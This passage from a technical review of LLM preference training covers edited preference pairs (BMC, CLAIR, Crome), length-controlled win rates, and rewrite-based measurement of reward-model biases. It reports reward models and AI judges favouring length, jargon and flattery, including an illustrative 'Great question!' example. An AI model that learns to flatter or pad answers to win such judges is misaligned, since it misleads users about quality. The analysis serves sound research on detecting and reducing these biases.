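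This works only if the model's responses vary in length. If $d$ is always 1, the verdicts determine only the sum of $q$ and $c$. If that sum is 0.2, for example, $q$ could be −0.4, 0.2 or 0.8 (with $c$ at 0.6, 0 or −0.6), which would give length-controlled win rates of 40, 55 or 69 percent. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect a problem of this kind in one of their results. Fine-tuning Llama on GPT-4 Turbo's answers made its responses 1,883 characters longer and raised its length-controlled win rate by 7.0 points, which seemed too high given the model's results on questions with known answers.

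A developer can also change the score by changing response length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled win rate of one Llama 3 8B model ranged from 23 to 29 percent depending on the length requested. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since an answer of a suitable length can be better. Length control also adjusts only for length, so any preference the judge has for markdown, jargon or flattery remains in $q$.

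### Shorter responses from BMC

The table gives the results of Jiang and colleagues on general instructions. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, and its win rates are raw.

| Model and training | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning only | 7.5% | 4.7% | 956 | 2.6% |
| DPO on original pairs | 16.0% | 14.8% | 1,713 | 17.6% |
| DPO on edited pairs | 20.6% | 14.4% | 1,269 | 16.8% |
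| Full BMC method | 22.4% | 16.8% | 1,285 | 18.1% |
| SimPO on original pairs | 21.3% | 18.9% | 1,718 | 26.6% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuning only | 8.1% | 5.9% | 998 | 2.2% |
| DPO on original pairs | 15.1% | 13.3% | 1,657 | 13.6% |
| DPO on edited pairs | 18.6% | 13.8% | 1,489 | 15.9% |
| Full BMC method | 20.8% | 16.6% | 1,317 | 17.6% |
| SimPO on original pairs | 16.8% | 14.4% | 1,906 | 18.4% |

(The lengths are for AlpacaEval 2. Jiang and colleagues describe them as tokens, but they are about three times the Arena-Hard lengths and are probably characters, AlpacaEval's usual unit.)

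For Llama, editing the pairs raised the length-controlled rate by 4.6 points, while the two raw rates fell slightly. The whole gain therefore comes from the length adjustment, which added 1.2 points to the raw rate after training on the original pairs and 6.2 after training on the edited ones. For Mistral, the raw rate rose by 0.5 points and the Arena-Hard rate by 2.3. With this many prompts, chance could explain any of these changes in the raw rates.

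The results still favour edited pairs to some extent. Llama won about as often with responses that were 26 percent shorter, even though the judge tends to reward length, so the content of its responses probably improved. The estimated size of that improvement depends on the adjustment for length.

The edited pairs reduced the growth in response length but did not stop it. Compared with their length after fine-tuning, Llama's responses grew by 757 characters with DPO on the original pairs and by 313 with DPO on the edited pairs. For Mistral, the increases were 659 and 491, so about three quarters of the growth remained. Jiang and colleagues say that edited pairs cut responses to about 75 percent of the length DPO otherwise produces, but the figure for Mistral without token weights is 90 percent.

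SimPO, which divides each response's log-probability by its length, uses no edited pairs, yet it beat the full BMC method on both raw win rates for Llama. The 8.5-point difference on Arena-Hard is about three standard errors. For Mistral, SimPO did better on Arena-Hard but worse on AlpacaEval 2. A developer who cares about raw win rates might therefore gain as much from changing the objective as from editing the data.

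BMC also helped less when the objective already accounted for length. The full method raised Llama's length-controlled win rate by 6.4 points with ordinary DPO, 2.9 points with R-DPO (which adds a length term to the loss), and only 0.6 points with SimPO. This suggests that part of BMC's benefit in this test overlaps with length control. That overlap cannot fully explain the smaller gains, because the gain was also small (2.3 points) with identity preference optimization, which does not account for length.

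### Longer responses from CLAIR

CLAIR's pairs had the opposite effect on length when D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama with DPO. The table shows the change in average response length, in characters, after training on CLAIR's pairs and on the on-policy pairs, in which GPT-4 Turbo chose between two of Llama's own answers.

| Objective | On-policy pairs | CLAIR pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +341 | +966 |
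| APO-zero | +484 | +520 |
| Paired KTO | +452 | +160 |

GPT-4 Turbo used the same prompts and criteria in both datasets, but in one it could only choose between Llama's two answers, while in the other it could revise them. A judge that favors detail can pick the longer answer, but a reviser can add detail that neither answer contains. This may explain the difference in length under DPO. The difference reversed under paired KTO, however, so the effect of the edits on length depends heavily on the objective.

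Another possible cause is that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues cut responses off at 512 tokens during training. If the revision was longer than the original, the cut could have removed the end-of-response marker from only the chosen text. The trained model could then have learned to keep writing.

Correlated pairs alone do not control response length. CLAIR's pairs shared more text than the on-policy pairs, yet training on them with DPO made responses longer. In BMC's "continue writing" control, where both responses in a pair have the same opening, Llama's responses averaged 1,756 characters, slightly more than with ordinary pairs.

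The revision instructions may matter more, since only CLAIR's prompt asked for engaging text. But neither prompt mentioned length, and the two experiments also differed in their starting models, rejected responses and number of passes over the data. Even when Lai and colleagues asked for small changes, their chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones.

A more likely explanation is the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses. BMC's edits should usually bring the two lengths closer, whereas CLAIR's reviser often adds to Llama's answer. To test this, researchers could have the same reviser edit the same responses with and without a length limit, then train on each set with the same objective. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest a reviser that does not increase length.

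### A wrong label in an edited pair

A wrong label can mislead BMC's reviser about style as well as facts. Suppose a user asks for the largest planet, and an annotator model that likes flattery labels the pair:

- Chosen: "Great question! The largest planet is Jupiter."
- Rejected: "Jupiter, which is about eleven times as wide as Earth."

The rejected response is more informative, but the reviser has to improve it by consulting the preferred one. The result might be "Great question! Jupiter, which is about eleven times as wide as Earth."

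The original responses differed in the flattery, the word order and the missing fact, while the edited pair differs only in the flattery. The edit therefore isolates the annotator's mistake just as it would isolate a correct judgement. BMC then reinforces the mistake by giving extra weight to the words "Great question".

### A reviser's own habits

Bias can also enter when the label is right. Suppose the rejected response says a spider has six legs and the chosen one says eight. The reviser writes "A spider has eight legs, not six, which sets it apart from an insect." The number is now correct, but the reviser also added a contrast and a fact that nobody requested.

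One such addition does little harm. Over thousands of pairs, however, the corrections concern different facts, while the reviser's habits recur. Edited pairs can even make a habit a more reliable sign of the chosen response than it would be in ordinary pairs. Suppose a contrast of this kind appears in 40 percent of chosen responses and 10 percent of rejected ones:

| Out of 100 pairs | Written independently | Made by a reviser that only adds contrasts |
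|---|---|---|
| Contrast only in the chosen response | 36 | 30 |
| Contrast only in the rejected response | 6 | 0 |
| Contrast in both or neither | 58 | 70 |

In the independent pairs, the contrast is sometimes in the rejected response, so a reward based on this feature alone would settle at $\log(36/6) \approx 1.8$. In the edited pairs, the contrast is never in the rejected response, so the loss would keep falling as the reward for a contrast grew. Real revisers also remove things, and a real model can learn from other features, but a developer should still count what the reviser adds before training on its pairs.

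One advantage of edited pairs is that a reviser can keep the length constant, which would prevent phrases from spreading just because the chosen responses are longer. Peng and colleagues found "not X, but Y" more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones in two public datasets. After they adjusted for length and the share of Chinese text, the odds ratios were 0.95 and 1.04, both compatible with no difference, so the phrase may have been more common in chosen responses partly because they were longer.

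### Measuring five biases with rewrites

Rewritten responses can also show which features a model favours. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used them to study length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other so that both versions would contain traces of rewriting.

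Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid online annotators did this for four features, and three of the researchers did it for vagueness, where the questions required knowledge of language technology. Bharadwaj and colleagues then calculated two rates for each model:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

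Here $m_i$ is 1 if the model prefers the exaggerated version in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, $h_i$ is the same for the human majority, and $N$ is the number of pairs. Skew is how often the model prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. A model can have the same skew as the majority and still disagree with it on every pair, for example if the model prefers the exaggerated version in one half of the pairs and the majority prefers it in the other half.

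Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, preferred the longer version in 60.1 percent of pairs, compared with 33.7 percent for people. They preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5 percent of pairs, compared with 20.9 percent for people. They chose lists 89.5 percent of the time, roughly as often as people did. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs. Three language-model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred flattering answers about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about half for people.

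The training data explains some of this. In 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs, when only one response used a list, it was chosen 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4 percent of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the models apparently turned modest imbalances into stronger preferences.

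### Training against the five biases

To reduce each bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues selected training pairs in which neither response had the feature, then used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature and added 250 ordinary examples for lists and jargon. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals.

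| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the skew to 45.2 percent for length, from 47.5 to about 23 percent for jargon, and from about 61 to 38.5 percent for vagueness. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

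The models' agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. For length, the models chose the longer version less often but were little better at choosing the version people preferred. This may be partly because people disagreed more about length than about vagueness. The agreement rates imply that all three human annotators agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs that had a majority winner, compared with more than half of the vagueness pairs.

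The models' skew toward lists was about the same as people's, and their skew toward flattery was lower. They had no excess preference to remove, so training pushed them too far the other way. The training pairs treat a feature as bad wherever it appears, so a developer first needs human judgements to find out whether the feature is bad.

These are not correlated pairs, because the chosen response is still the original one and can differ from the rewritten rejected response in many ways. The method changes the balance of the dataset by putting the unwanted feature in the rejected responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained only reward models, so they did not test whether chatbots trained with these reward models would write less jargon. GPT-4o made both the training and the test rewrites, so the models could have learned its particular way of writing jargon. Learning to reject all rewritten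 text would not have helped on the test, where both versions are rewrites.

### Edits to one quality at a time

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on pairs much closer to BMC's. In their method, Crome, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these qualities, and the original and its rewrite form a pair.

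Srivastava and colleagues accept that other features may change along with the intended one, as when an answer becomes longer as it becomes clearer. They therefore place the same two answers under an unrelated question and label them a tie, because the longer answer should not score higher when neither is relevant. The tie acts as a soft label of 0.5, which pulls the two rewards together.

The tie pairs address a reviser's habits without requiring a list of them in advance. But a reward model could learn to ignore length only when an answer is off topic. Crome's average accuracy on RewardBench was up to 5.4 points higher than that of standard reward models, with gains of up to 13.2 points on safety and 7.2 on reasoning. It also chose better responses from larger sets of candidates, where unusual flaws are more likely to appear. Ordinary DPO pairs have no tie label, so a developer would have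 to change the loss to use this idea without a reward model.

Rewrites can also test other methods. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) compares rewrites of chosen responses that differ in length but not content, and finds that its reward models do not systematically favour the longer ones. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) points out that methods such as Crome can be effective but usually lack a proof that they remove bias.

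### When one model family labels, revises and judges

In BMC's experiments on general instructions, GPT-4 models rated the original responses, edited the rejected ones and judged the trained models. If GPT-4 is biased toward certain phrasing, it can favor that phrasing in the labels, add it in the edits and favor it again in the evaluation. The trained model's win rate could then rise only because it had learned to use that phrasing. Self-preference, discussed earlier, makes this more likely.

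Two results suggest that the reviser contributes little to this circularity. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct replaced GPT-4 as BMC's reviser, the length-controlled win rate fell only from 22.4 to 21.8 percent, compared with 16.0 for ordinary DPO. Most of the gain therefore does not require GPT-4's edits, although GPT-4 models still labelled the data and judged the results. In the CLAIR experiments, a GPT-4 judge gave better scores to the model trained on Llama's own answers than to the one trained on GPT-4 Turbo's revisions. A strong preference for GPT-4's style should have produced the opposite result.

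Using different model families for the three roles would be a better safeguard. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the GPT judge favoured "not X, but Y" much less than Claude did, and Claude had also sorted the phrases. But models from different companies share many errors, so they can also share stylistic preferences.

BMC's gains on questions with known answers do not depend on a judge's preferences. But "Great question! Jupiter" is as correct as "Jupiter", so these gains do not show whether edited pairs reduce verbosity or flattery.

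People would have to compare the responses to settle whether the length-controlled gain reflects a real improvement. Researchers could train two copies of a model with DPO, one on the original pairs and one on the edited pairs, and show people both copies' answers to 400 prompts in random order. The standard error would be about 2.5 points. If people chose the shorter answers from the edited-data copy 57 percent of the time, the gain would be real. A result near 50 percent would mean the shorter answers were about as good and quicker to read. A result well below 50 percent would mean the length adjustment or the GPT-4 judge had overrated them.

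Human raters can share a bias too, as the results for lists suggest. Researchers should therefore also measure features such as length, lists and stock phrases in the model's answers before and after training, because these measurements don't require a judge of quality.
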